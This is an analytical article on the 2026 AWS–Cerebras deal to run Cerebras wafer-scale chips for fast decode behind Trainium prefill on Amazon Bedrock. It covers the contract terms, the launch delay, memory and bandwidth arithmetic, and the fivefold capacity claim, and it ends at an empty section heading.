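# The March 2026 AWS–Cerebras deal: what it means for Cerebras and for AWS's inference strategy

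## What AWS and Cerebras agreed, and what has happened since

On 13 March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, and Cerebras Systems, a California company that makes very large AI chips, announced that AWS would install Cerebras's machines in its data centers. AWS customers would use them through Amazon Bedrock, its existing service for selling access to AI models. The companies would also build a joint system in which Amazon's own chip, Trainium, processes the customer's prompt and Cerebras's chip generates the answer. In the press release, Amazon (2026) promised a launch "in the next couple of months". In August, Cerebras postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2027.

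### The companies and their products

AWS rents computing power, storage and software to other businesses. It is one of the hyperscalers, the few companies, including Microsoft and Google, that run cloud data centers at the largest scale. AWS also designs its own AI chips. The deal with Cerebras, a much smaller chip company, bears on AWS's strategy because every Cerebras system it installs does work that Amazon might have kept for its own chips.

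Amazon Bedrock lets customers send prompts to AI models and get responses without managing any hardware. It offers Amazon's own Nova models and models from other developers, including OpenAI. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that in less than six months on Bedrock, its models had grown faster than any other provider's. Because customers choose a model and AWS handles the hardware, AWS can run Bedrock on an unfamiliar chip without customers having to learn to program it.

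Trainium is Amazon's chip for AI training and inference (running a trained model to answer requests). The current generation, Trainium3, keeps its data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and has a large capacity. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium, and OpenAI has committed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

Cerebras was founded in 2016 and delivered its first systems in 2020. Chipmakers normally print many chips on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras makes the whole wafer into one processor. Its current chip, the WSE-3, has an area of 46,225 square millimeters, 58 times that of Nvidia's B200, according to the prospectus that Cerebras (2026) filed for its stock market listing in May. Wafers always have flaws, and the design uses spare circuits to route around them. For years the company mostly sold hardware to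 a few buyers. It opened its own inference cloud in August 2024, and in December 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity under a contract it values at more than $20 billion.

The CS-3 is the machine that AWS agreed to install. It is a water-cooled unit about the size of a mini-fridge, and it holds one WSE-3 together with power and networking equipment. The chip carries 44 gigabytes of SRAM, a very fast kind of memory that sits on the processor itself and takes up a lot of its area. Cerebras gives the memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the computing cores, as 21 petabytes per second. (Some press reports have 27, which matches the chip's separate figure for traffic between cores, 214 petabits per second, converted to bytes.)

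### Tokens, speed and throughput

Language models process and generate text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. They answer a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. This takes a lot of arithmetic, but the chip can do it in parallel. The model also stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. The chip cannot start a token until it has finished the previous one, and it has to read the model from memory again each time. The speed of decode therefore depends mostly on how fast memory can deliver data, and decode usually accounts for most of the time a user spends waiting.

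Most AI chips do both stages of inference, prefill and decode. The AWS–Cerebras design is "disaggregated," meaning it runs the stages on separate machines, with Trainium for prefill and the CS-3 for decode. Running both on the same machine is called "aggregated" inference.

The debate about the deal involves two measures of performance that are easy to confuse. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives, and throughput is the total number per second that a system produces for all its users. Suppose one machine serves 200 people at 50 tokens per second each, and another serves five people at 1,000 each. The second machine is twenty times faster for each person, but its throughput is 5,000 tokens per second, half that of the first. If both machines cost the same to run, each token from the second costs twice as much.

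Output speed matters most when answers are long. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reported running GPT-5.6 Sol, a large OpenAI model, at 750 tokens per second. A 3,000-token answer takes four seconds at that rate, and 40 seconds at a tenth of it. When AI coding agents plan, test and revise, they produce a lot of text that no one reads closely, and someone is often waiting for them to finish.

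Cerebras chief executive Andrew Feldman described a trade-off between speed and throughput on the company's 12 August earnings call, which 杨 published in Chinese translation in *Cerebras电话会* (2026). He said that chips with HBM reach high throughput only at low output speeds, and that their throughput falls sharply when an operator configures them to run faster. Chips that rely on SRAM, he said, are very fast but have only moderate throughput. Feldman has an interest in drawing the contrast starkly, but he was also conceding a weakness in his own product that the joint design with AWS is meant to reduce.

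### The March announcement

The plan connects servers with Trainium chips to CS-3 systems through AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) network. Trainium processes the prompt and sends the KV cache over EFA to the CS-3, which generates the output. David Brown, the AWS vice president in charge of computing and machine learning services, said the result would be "an order of magnitude faster" than what was then available. He did not specify a model or a competing service, so the claim is hard to check.

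The companies announced two offerings but described them in a different order. Amazon led with the joint Trainium and CS-3 service, without naming the models it would run at launch. It added that "later this year" AWS would also offer Nova and open-weight models, which are published for anyone to run, on Cerebras hardware. In a blog post the same day, Cerebras (2026) started with Nova and the open-weight models on CS-3 systems and presented the joint design as a further collaboration. Cerebras also wrote that AWS will support both aggregated and disaggregated setups. It recommended the disaggregated setup for large, stable workloads but still considered the aggregated one ideal for customers with a changing mix of long prompts and long answers, which it said was most of them. Most customers may therefore use the aggregated setup most of the time, even though the disaggregated one drew more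 attention.

Cerebras promised that the joint design would provide five times as much "high-speed token capacity" from the same hardware footprint. Each user would get output at about the speed a CS-3 already delivers, but the same equipment could serve about five times as many users. SiliconANGLE's *AWS will bring Cerebras' wafer-size WSE-3 chip to its cloud platform* (2026) confused this throughput gain with a speed gain, reporting that the design should make models generate output five times faster. Higher throughput is arguably more useful to AWS because it directly affects the cost of producing fast output.

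Amazon called AWS the first cloud provider for Cerebras's disaggregated system and said the system was "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock". Customers therefore have to use Bedrock to reach the AWS service. The wording does not bar Cerebras from building similar systems with other companies, and "first" suggests that both sides expected others to follow. In the copy of the release that Cerebras (2026) posted for its own investors, the same sentence reads "available soon". Cerebras has since announced disaggregated systems with two other chipmakers, AMD in the summer and NVIDIA in December. AWS customers can also buy Cerebras's own cloud service through AWS Marketplace, an online store for other companies' products. Under the March deal, by contrast, AWS houses the hardware and sells the service itself.

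In March, neither company disclosed the price of the hardware, the price of the tokens customers would buy, or how many CS-3 systems AWS would take. Cerebras has described the length of the arrangement only as "multi-year", a term Cerebras (2026) repeated in its first-quarter results in June.

### What the prospectus adds

The May prospectus is more informative than the press release because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their important contracts and the risks attached to them. Cerebras disclosed that the March agreement was a term sheet, a short document that fixes the main points of a deal before the lawyers write the full contracts. Its binding parts cover pricing, exclusivity, minimum capacity and "certain other protections in favor of AWS", as well as an initial lease of more than one year. The full contracts did not yet exist, and Cerebras warned investors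 that the two sides might disagree over them and might never reach a final agreement.

The terms favor AWS. It begins by leasing the systems, with options to buy hardware later, so it can try the technology without a large purchase. The first deployment depends on "specified technical milestones", which Cerebras did not describe. Cerebras also owes AWS a minimum amount of capacity, under what it calls "our minimum capacity commitments to AWS". It is not public how much of that capacity AWS has promised to pay for beyond the first lease. Cerebras says the agreement may account for a material share of its revenue if AWS's leases and purchases grow enough.

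The binding terms include exclusivity, but Cerebras did not explain what it covers. Cerebras's contract with OpenAI bars it from selling certain products to named competitors, and the AWS term could be similar. The AWS term did not prevent the AMD and Nvidia partnerships or a deal with AWS's direct rival Microsoft, which Wheatley reported in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026).

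Cerebras also committed to issue AWS a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 2,696,678 non-voting shares at $100 each and lasts seven years. AWS earns the right to exercise it mainly by buying products "in volumes substantially beyond the initial lease", though Cerebras mentioned other triggers without listing them. At the $185 that investors paid in the May offering, the full warrant would have been worth about $229 million after the cost of exercising it, and the shares would have amounted to about 1.25% of those outstanding. A warrant like this works as a volume discount, and Cerebras accounts for it that way, deducting the value of warrants it grants to customers from the revenue it reports.

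Cerebras gave OpenAI a far larger warrant than it gave AWS. OpenAI's warrant covers 33.4 million shares at an exercise price close to zero, worth some $6.2 billion at the offering price, and vests in full only if OpenAI buys 2 gigawatts of capacity. The two warrants are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI had firmly committed to buy 750 megawatts and had lent Cerebras $1 billion. But the gap gives some idea of how much business each side expected when it signed. AWS's warrant gives it an incentive to expand a deal that looks modest at the start.

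In August, Feldman told analysts that Cerebras's remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, stood at about $25 billion and included nothing from AWS or any other hyperscaler. The full AWS contracts may still have been unsigned, or the deal may have been left out because companies generally report income from leases separately from this figure.

### The launch date

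The March release suggested a start around May with the phrase "the next couple of months", although its body text said only "in the coming months". The prospectus of 13 May gives no date. In their letter to investors, the founders wrote only that customers would "soon" be able to reach Cerebras through the AWS cloud.

On 12 August, Cerebras wrote in its second-quarter release that it now expected to bring disaggregated inference to Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027. On the call, Feldman specified general availability, meaning that any customer could use it. This is roughly eight to ten months later than first promised. On this schedule, the other promise from March, that open-weight models and Nova would arrive on Cerebras hardware before the end of 2026, will also be missed unless AWS releases the simpler aggregated version by then.

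Feldman did not explain the delay when he gave the new date. The technical milestones and unfinished contracts described in the prospectus could each have added months, but this is guesswork. Splitting prefill from decode is probably not the obstacle in itself, because Cerebras announced its AMD partnership only a few weeks before the August call and still expected that version to be in production in the fourth quarter of 2026, ahead of the AWS one. Connecting Cerebras's machines to Trainium and EFA, and bringing them up to the security and reliability standards AWS applies to its own servers, may well be harder than pairing them with a standard GPU rack. "In production" is also a lower bar than general availability on a hyperscaler's cloud service.

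Delay matters more than usual because both companies' hardware is changing. On the same call, Feldman said that Cerebras would present its fourth-generation system the following week and that a fifth was on schedule for the second half of 2027. If AWS opens the service with the CS-3 systems named in March, it will be running on hardware that already has a successor.

On 1 December, at its annual re:Invent conference, AWS unveiled Trainium3SR, as Dotson reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026). The system pairs Trainium3 with a new SRAM chip of Amazon's own. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Trainium3 handles prefill and the new chip handles decode, which is the job AWS gave Cerebras in March. AWS previewed this in-house alternative to Cerebras's chip before Cerebras's service had reached general availability.

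One view of these events is that AWS needs Cerebras because customers want very fast output that Amazon's existing chips cannot provide. Another is that Cerebras is a stopgap until Trainium3SR is ready in quantity. A third is that speed matters less than either company suggests, since most customers would be better served by slower, cheaper output.

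## How prompt processing and text generation are split between two chips

The AWS–Cerebras design runs prefill (prompt processing) on Trainium and decode (text generation) on the CS-3, because prefill depends mainly on how much arithmetic a chip can do and decode on its memory bandwidth. A few calculations show why the wafer is fast and how credible the promised fivefold gain in capacity is.

### Why the stages suit different hardware

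A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. To process one token, a chip fetches each weight from memory and performs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. During prefill, the chip already has the whole prompt, so it can fetch a weight once and apply it to every token. With a 10,000-token prompt, the chip performs 20,000 operations per fetch. During decode for a single user, it performs only two per fetch and has to fetch the same weight again for the next token.

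Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations performed per byte fetched. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses it to compare chips of very different designs. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth gives a break-even intensity, which work must exceed to keep the arithmetic units busy rather than waiting for data.

*AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration* (Burke, 2026) gives Trainium3's peak speed as 2.5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) describes four stacks of HBM whose data rates work out to 4.9 terabytes per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a break-even value of about 510 operations per byte. If each weight takes one byte, decode for one user performs two operations per byte, so the arithmetic units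 are idle more than 99% of the time. Prefill passes the break-even value once the prompt is longer than about 250 tokens.

The WSE-3 has the opposite balance, with high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts its usable arithmetic at 15.6 quadrillion operations per second, an eighth of the 125 quadrillion that Cerebras advertises. The advertised figure assumes that the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they multiply by zero. With 21 petabytes per second of bandwidth, a workload needs only 0.74 operations per byte to keep the wafer's cores busy, so on paper even generating text for one user is enough.

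However, 15.6 quadrillion is not a lot for so much silicon. Xie and colleagues put a single Nvidia GB300 GPU at about 15 quadrillion, but that is for 4-bit numbers, which take less work to multiply. They estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion memory server cost about $450,000. A CS-3 used for prefill is an expensive way to do arithmetic, and most of its memory bandwidth goes unused.

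Batching lets operators of HBM chips use much of the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The chip fetches a weight once and applies it to the next token of many users, which gives it high throughput. Batching helps less with long conversations. Each user has a separate KV cache, as Patel and Singh point out, and the chip must reread each cache for every token.

Researchers first proposed separating the stages with ordinary GPUs in mind, and Splitwise and DistServe were two of the early research systems to try it. When one machine handles both stages, a long new prompt delays the answers that machine is already generating for other users. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) describes how DistServe, a 2024 project, used separate pools of machines to meet targets for both the wait before the first token and the pace of later tokens.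 An alternative called chunked prefill keeps both stages on one machine and processes the prompt in pieces between other users' tokens. Doubleword's *The case for disaggregated LLM serving* finds it disappointing in practice, because the chip has to reread the earlier part of the KV cache for each new piece.

Separate pools help even if their chips are identical. AWS and Cerebras are also choosing a different chip for each pool.

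### The limit on one user's output speed

A chip cannot finish a token until it has read every weight that the model uses for it. This puts a ceiling on how fast any one user can receive text:

output speed per user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses all its weights, or parameters, for every token. If it has 70 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each, the chip has to read 140 GB per token. A Trainium3 chip can read 4.9 terabytes per second, so it can give one user at most 35 tokens per second.

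The real figure would be lower. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes that an Nvidia H100 sustains at most 75% of its rated bandwidth, and the same limit would lower the Trainium3 chip's ceiling from 35 to 26 tokens per second. The chip also has to read the KV cache, which Patel and Singh calculate at 42.9 GB for Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model of this size, with a context of 128,000 tokens. Reading that cache along with the weights would lower the ceiling from 35 to 27 even at full bandwidth.

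Model developers can raise the ceiling by reducing how much data the chip has to read. At 4 bits per weight, the same model shrinks to 35 GB and the ceiling rises to 140 tokens per second. Many recent models also use a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion per token. The chip reads only those but has to store all 46.7 billion, since the next token may need different ones. Mixture-of-experts models therefore reduce the need for bandwidth much more than the need for memory capacity, which the wafer is short of.

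By this formula, the wafer, at 21 petabytes per second, could generate at most 150,000 tokens per second on the dense 70-billion-parameter model, about 4,300 times the maximum for one Trainium3 chip.

### Why thousands of times the bandwidth gives about ten times the speed

In practice the wafer's lead is much smaller. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, credits Cerebras's chip with 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of a typical GB300 GPU, and a diagram in the same passage puts decode at ten times as fast. (The 5,400 appears to refer to the newer CS-4, which has twice the CS-3's bandwidth.)

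Part of the difference comes from comparing a whole wafer with one chip. To run a model faster on HBM chips, operators split each layer across many of them, so each chip reads only a share of the weights. Patel and colleagues expected most Trainium3 chips delivered in 2026 to go into groups of 64. Such a group reads about 314 terabytes per second in total, which reduces the wafer's advantage from 4,300 times to 67 times.

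Most of the remaining difference comes from delays that more bandwidth cannot shorten. When chips share a layer, each produces a partial result, and they have to exchange these before they can go on. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research arm, give the time per token as

time per token = the longer of (computing time, memory-reading time) + waiting time

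One estimate assumes three exchanges between chips per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so its 240 exchanges add 0.36 milliseconds to the time needed for each token. With 128 HBM chips and 8-bit weights, reading the memory takes only about 0.14 milliseconds. Even with infinitely fast memory, such a system would generate fewer than 2,800 tokens per second.

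In the same model, Davies and colleagues get 486 tokens per second for one user from 8 chips, about 1,200 from 32 and about 2,100 from 128, so 16 times the hardware gives little more than four times the speed. These are upper limits that ignore the overhead of real software. *FLINT* (2026), which studies adding flash memory to AI systems, finds that communication and synchronization take up 52% to 85% of the time per token when HBM systems handle one to four long requests at once.

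A wafer avoids most of the delay of sending data between chips, but the WSE-3 still takes time to combine partial results from the 900,000 cores that share each calculation. *WaferLLM* (2025), an experimental inference system for Cerebras hardware, includes a purpose-built routine for combining them. Davies and colleagues assume at least 0.8 microseconds per exchange on a hypothetical wafer smaller than Cerebras's. Over 240 exchanges, that adds up to 0.19 milliseconds per token, while reading 140 GB at 21 petabytes per second takes less than 0.007 milliseconds. On these assumptions, the wafer's maximum speed falls from 150,000 tokens per second to about 5,000.

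Published speeds are roughly in line with this. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) gives 100 tokens per second per user as a realistic speed for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and 2,000 for the CS-3 on frontier models. The CS-3 figure looks high, since Cerebras itself reported 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By these figures, the CS-3 is between 7.5 and 20 times as fast as Blackwell GPUs. David Brown's "order of magnitude" is therefore plausible if he was comparing the new service with ordinary GPU services.

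### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer sends Bedrock a 100,000-token prompt, such as a large part of a software project, for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B.

Trainium first runs the whole prompt through the model's 80 layers, computing a key and a value for every token in each layer. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to each later token, and the value holds the information that later tokens take from it. These keys and values make up the KV cache. For a 100,000-token prompt, applying the weights takes 14 quadrillion operations, and comparing the tokens with one another takes roughly as many again. Eight Trainium3 chips would need about 1.4 seconds at their full rated speed, and longer in practice.

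The size of the cache follows from the model's design. Llama 3 70B keeps eight sets of keys and values per layer, known as key-value heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. At two bytes per number, every token adds

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB

and 100,000 tokens make about 33 GB.

EFA then carries the cache to the CS-3 using remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory without going through the operating system. A CS-3 has twelve network connections of 100 gigabits per second each, or 1.2 terabits (150 gigabytes) per second in total. At that rate, 33 GB takes about 0.22 seconds. Patel and colleagues expected most Trainium3 racks to give each chip 200 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, so six chips would have to send at once to fill the CS-3's connections.

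Networks rarely reach their rated speed. Mooncake is a system for storing and moving KV caches. In results presented to the IETF, an internet standards body, it moved a 40 GB cache from the same Llama model at 87 gigabytes per second over connections rated at 100, but at only 190 over connections rated at 400. At 87% of its rated network speed, the CS-3 would take 0.25 seconds to receive the cache in the example.

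The customer doesn't have to wait for the whole transfer. Momento, a company that sells data caching, describes a method in which the prefill chip sends each layer's keys and values as soon as they are ready, while it works on the next layer. Prefill takes several times as long as the transfer in this example, so most of the transfer could happen during prefill. A model of this size also has to span several wafers. Each wafer has its own network connections and needs only the part of the cache for its own layers, which shortens the transfer further.

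Finally, the wafers decode. They hold the cache in SRAM beside the weights, generate a token, add its key and value to the cache, and start on the next token. At 750 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes about 0.7 seconds, half as long as the prefill. GeekRadar notes that faster output helps someone waiting on a long document query only once the output has started.

Cerebras has run this kind of handover since November with AMD's GPUs in place of Trainium, and NVIDIA described the same split for its own GPUs in December. Talpade lists AWS among the early partners that already have access to Cerebras's software for the handover. Partners can use all of the software, or use only the decode part and connect their own prefill system to it.

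### What fits in 44 gigabytes

Llama 3 70B's 140 GB of weights need at least four wafers. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras uses four. Together they hold 176 GB, which leaves 36 GB for everything else. The 33 GB cache from the example would take up nearly all of that, so four CS-3 systems could serve only one such customer at once. With 8-bit weights, they could serve three.

A model with 1.1 trillion parameters at 4 bits each occupies 550 GB. Storing its weights takes 13 wafers at 44 GB each, not counting the key-value cache. Four Trainium3 chips, with 144 GB each, could hold the same weights.

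Fetching weights from outside the wafer as they are needed would be too slow. At 150 gigabytes per second, fetching 140 GB would take almost a second for every token. Cerebras instead uses pipeline parallelism, in which each wafer permanently stores the weights for a block of consecutive layers and passes only a small intermediate result to the next wafer. Each token occupies one wafer at a time, so a 13-wafer system needs at least 13 batches of requests in progress to keep every wafer busy. Each batch has its own KV cache, which must fit in the SRAM left over after the weights are stored.

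Adding faster network connections is hard because of how Cerebras makes the chip. The manufacturer prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer and wires the copies together. Xie and colleagues explain that any extra network circuitry would have to appear in all 84 copies, but only those near the edge could connect it to anything, so most of it would go unused.

Long contexts make the shortage worse, and they are common in coding, the work for which Cerebras most often advertises its speed. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median length of about 96,000 tokens. Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 at the time. In August, Xie and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 20 wafers to run at all with a million-token context. Serving 256 requests at once would take about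 40 wafers, which would cost more than $20 million.

Each CS-3 has a companion server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, which can hold the KV caches of users who are not currently receiving output. The caches can also be made smaller. Multi-head latent attention, a technique from DeepSeek, shrinks the cache to roughly a tenth of the size that the original transformer design would need, according to Patel and Singh. Llama 3 70B already achieves much of that reduction by sharing its key-value heads. Smaller caches also take less time to transfer from Trainium, so the joint design will work better with models that have them.

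Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4, the successor to the CS-3, on 18 August. Each CS-4 rack holds three WSE-3 Turbo chips, which have the same design as the WSE-3 but run about twice as fast. Memory and network bandwidth double, while SRAM stays at 44 GB, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026).

| | Trainium3 | WSE-3 (in the CS-3) | WSE-3 Turbo (in the CS-4) |
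|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip or wafer | 144 GB HBM | 44 GB SRAM | 44 GB SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 21 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Network bandwidth | 0.2–0.4 Tb/s | 1.2 Tb/s | 2.4 Tb/s |
| Delay between wafers | n/a | 5 microseconds | 2 microseconds |
| Time to receive a 33 GB KV cache | n/a | 0.22 s | 0.11 s |
| Chips or wafers for 1.1 trillion 4-bit weights | 4 | 13 | 13 |

For the joint design with AWS, the CS-4's most useful change is its network hardware, which has twice the bandwidth and sits in a module that operators can replace. Xie and colleagues think Cerebras made the module replaceable with AWS in mind, because AWS would like to attach its own EFA cards. But a large model needs as many wafers as before. Extrapolating from internal tests, Cerebras says the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per weight,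 such a model would fill 114 wafers, or 38 racks, and draw about 5 megawatts.

A newer manufacturing process would not add much memory either, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras moved to a more advanced process between the second and third generations of its wafer and gained only 4 GB of SRAM.

### Testing the fivefold claim

In March, Cerebras promised five times as much high-speed capacity from the same hardware footprint. The logic is easy to set out. Suppose a wafer that does both jobs spends a share f of its time on prefill and the rest on decode. If Trainium takes over all the prefill, the wafer can decode all the time, and its output rises by a factor of

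1 ÷ (1 − f)

If prefill took half the wafer's time, output doubles. A fivefold gain requires f to be 80%.

That seems high. Amazon wrote in its announcement that decode typically accounts for most of the inference time, which would put f below 50% and the gain below twofold. Davies and colleagues describe a DeepSeek setup that also suggests a lower figure, with ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill.

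Both statements, however, fit conventional chips, on which decode is slow. The wafer speeds up decode far more than it speeds up prefill, so prefill takes up a larger share of what remains. On paper, arithmetic limits the wafer in both stages, and a prompt token costs it about as much time as an output token. Prefill would then take 80% of its time if prompts were four times as long as answers. Coding agents easily exceed that ratio, and Burke reports that Cerebras regards them as heavy on prefill. (Later in the same note he calls agents' work "decode-heavy", so the industry's vocabulary is not much help.)

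Prompt length alone overstates the share, though. A coding agent resends much of the same conversation at every step, and an inference system that has kept the KV cache from the previous step only has to process the new tokens. A 96,000-token request may contain a few thousand of these. The value of f depends on how often the system can reuse a cache, and Cerebras has not published that figure.

The formula also leaves out the hardware that takes over prefill. If Trainium servers used a fifth of the combined system's space or power, the wafers would have only four fifths and would need to produce 6.25 times as much for the whole system to reach a fivefold gain. That puts f at 84%. If Trainium and the wafers each used half, f would have to be 90%. But moving prefill elsewhere also frees some SRAM and ends the interruptions to decode, so the wafers may gain more than the formula implies.

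Two weeks after the announcement, Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) explained the design and still described the fivefold gain as expected. Cerebras published a measurement in November. On the 14th, it switched its public service for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, from CS-3 systems alone to CS-3 systems with AMD Instinct GPUs for prefill. Talpade's data cover about four hours that day and show throughput per megawatt rising to five times its earlier level after the switch. He writes that output speed per user did not fall.

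This is good evidence that the method works on real traffic, and a fivefold gain is too large to be noise. It is weaker evidence for the AWS service. Cerebras measured throughput per megawatt, but its March promise was about hardware footprint, and the two can differ a good deal if the GPUs take up a lot of space, or very little, for the power they draw. The test also used AMD's chips, not Trainium, and the model was small by current standards. Its weights would fit on two wafers at 4 bits, so the test did not involve the long chains of wafers that a trillion-parameter model needs.

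Talpade's chart shows only the ratio between the two setups. It omits the number of GPUs, the typical prompt length and the share of requests that reused a cache, so outsiders cannot work out f or predict the gain for other traffic. GeekRadar notes that the December announcement with Nvidia came with no comparable result.

Cerebras also advertises up to ten times as much throughput per watt for the "CS-4 solution" as for the CS-3. Little of this gain can come from the new wafer, which Xie and colleagues calculate uses nearly twice the power for twice the performance. Most of it presumably comes from moving prefill to other chips, in which case it is largely the same saving already counted in the fivefold claim.

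### When one machine is better

Cerebras recommended the aggregated setup for customers whose mix of prompts and answers keeps changing, because a disaggregated system has a fixed amount of hardware for each stage. If customers start sending shorter prompts and asking for longer answers, the prefill chips sit idle while requests queue for the wafers. If prompts get longer, the wafers sit idle until prefill finishes. A CS-3 that does both jobs can change how it divides its time between them.

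Xie and colleagues describe two such shifts from recent years. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, increased the amount of decode. Agents that reuse their KV caches then reduced the amount of prefill. A company that buys hardware to last five years or more is unlikely to choose a ratio of prefill to decode hardware that stays right the whole time.

AWS can cope with this better than most because it has other uses for Trainium. Burke expects it to adjust the number of chips on each side as demand changes, and idle Trainium servers could go back to training models or serving slower requests. The wafers are good for little besides fast decode, so AWS would do well to buy only as many as it can keep busy and use Trainium to handle changes in demand.

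Using one machine also makes sense for short prompts. Modular, an AI software company, reports that disaggregation lowered performance by 20% to 30% in its tests when the workload was too small or the setup was poorly tuned. It advises doing prefill on the decode machine when prompts are short or when that machine already holds most of the KV cache. At its full rated speed, a wafer would process a 1,000-token prompt to Llama 3 70B in about 9 milliseconds, so moving prefill to a second machine would save very little wafer time and add a network transfer that can fail.

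Follow-up messages complicate this split. To process a customer's second question, Trainium needs the keys and values for the whole conversation, including the first answer, which the wafer generated. Either the wafer sends back the answer's keys and values or Trainium recomputes them. If the new question is short, it is simpler for the wafer to process it directly.

Splitting the work between two chips makes the system harder to run. Nancy Zheng, who leads inference engineering at Cerebras, wrote in the abstract of a November talk at QCon, a software conference, that her team has to balance capacity between the two kinds of machine, trace faults in requests that pass from one to the other, and handle hardware failures without cutting off answers in progress. AWS could avoid some of this work by sending long prompts to the joint system and short ones to CS-3 systems working alone. Cerebras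 expects most customers to want access to both setups so they can choose between them for each workload.

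## The case that AWS needs an outside chip for fast output

AWS, Cerebras and the analysts who welcomed the deal argue that customers wanted much faster output than AWS's own hardware could deliver, and that AWS could add Cerebras's chip without displacing Trainium. There is strong evidence that AWS needed a second type of chip, but the claim that it had to buy one from another company depends mostly on timing.

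### The argument in its supporters' terms

David Brown gave AWS's reason in Amazon's March press release. He said that "speed remains a critical bottleneck" for work such as real-time coding assistance, and that splitting each request between Trainium and the CS-3 lets each system do what it does best.

Cerebras made the case for coding in more detail, writing that agentic coding generates about 15 times as many tokens per query as chat. It gave no source for the figure, but the consequence is easy to work out. If a chat answer has 500 tokens, a coding answer has 7,500. At 100 tokens per second, a realistic speed for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the chat answer takes 5 seconds and the coding answer 75. At 750 tokens per second, the coding answer takes 10. Nobody reads 100 tokens per second, so a chat user gains little from the extra speed. A coding agent can't start its next step until the answer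 is complete, and it may take dozens of steps to finish a task. (It also spends time running tests, which a faster AI chip does not shorten, so the whole task speeds up by less than the output does.)

Brendan Burke is an analyst at Futurum, a research firm that does business with companies it covers. He argues that no single chip design today combines the memory capacity of HBM with the speed of SRAM, so a cloud provider that wants both has to pair two chips. Amazon's later results support him. Dotson reports that Ergo, an open-weight model Amazon released in December, generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 when an SRAM chip takes over decode. But that SRAM chip was Amazon's own, so the result shows that AWS needed an SRAM chip, not that it needed one from Cerebras.

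Burke's evidence that customers will pay for speed is that Anthropic charges six times its normal price for output twice as fast and still struggles to meet demand. Some customers clearly value speed highly, although the shortage may also mean that Anthropic set aside little capacity for the faster service. Those customers were also paying for Claude, Anthropic's model, and programmers who want a particular model may not switch to another for speed. In March, AWS named only Nova and open-weight models for Cerebras hardware, and Burke lists whether Anthropic and OpenAI will put their models on the fast tier as an open question.

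Nafea Bshara, an AWS vice president who co-founded Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design group, described the deal as a way to offer customers a choice. "Our job is to push the speed and lower the price," he said, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*. One chip can't easily do both, because output speed trades off against throughput. AWS therefore plans to keep selling a cheaper service that runs on Trainium alone, alongside a faster one that adds Cerebras. Andrew Feldman accepted this division of the market, saying that customers who want slow inference will find cheaper ways to get it.

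Trainium remains central to this plan because it processes the prompts for the joint service, so AWS sells Trainium time along with the fast output. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy wrote in his April letter to shareholders that Bedrock already ran most of its inference on Trainium. Two articles about the deal therefore overstate how much help the chip needed. Techstrong IT's *AWS and Cerebras Team Up to Accelerate AI Inference in the Cloud* described the deal as a chance for AWS to broaden the role of a chip it first positioned for training, and Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium* made a stronger claim in its headline.

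Jassy's letter also suggests why AWS would want Cerebras's machines in its own data centers. He wrote that customers want inference to run near their other applications and data to reduce delays, and that more of those applications and data are in AWS than anywhere else. Cerebras already sold access to its own cloud through AWS Marketplace, but requests to that service have to leave AWS's data centers. The extra network delay matters more as output gets faster, because a fixed delay is a larger share of a shorter wait.

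### What AWS had in March 2026, and what it lacked

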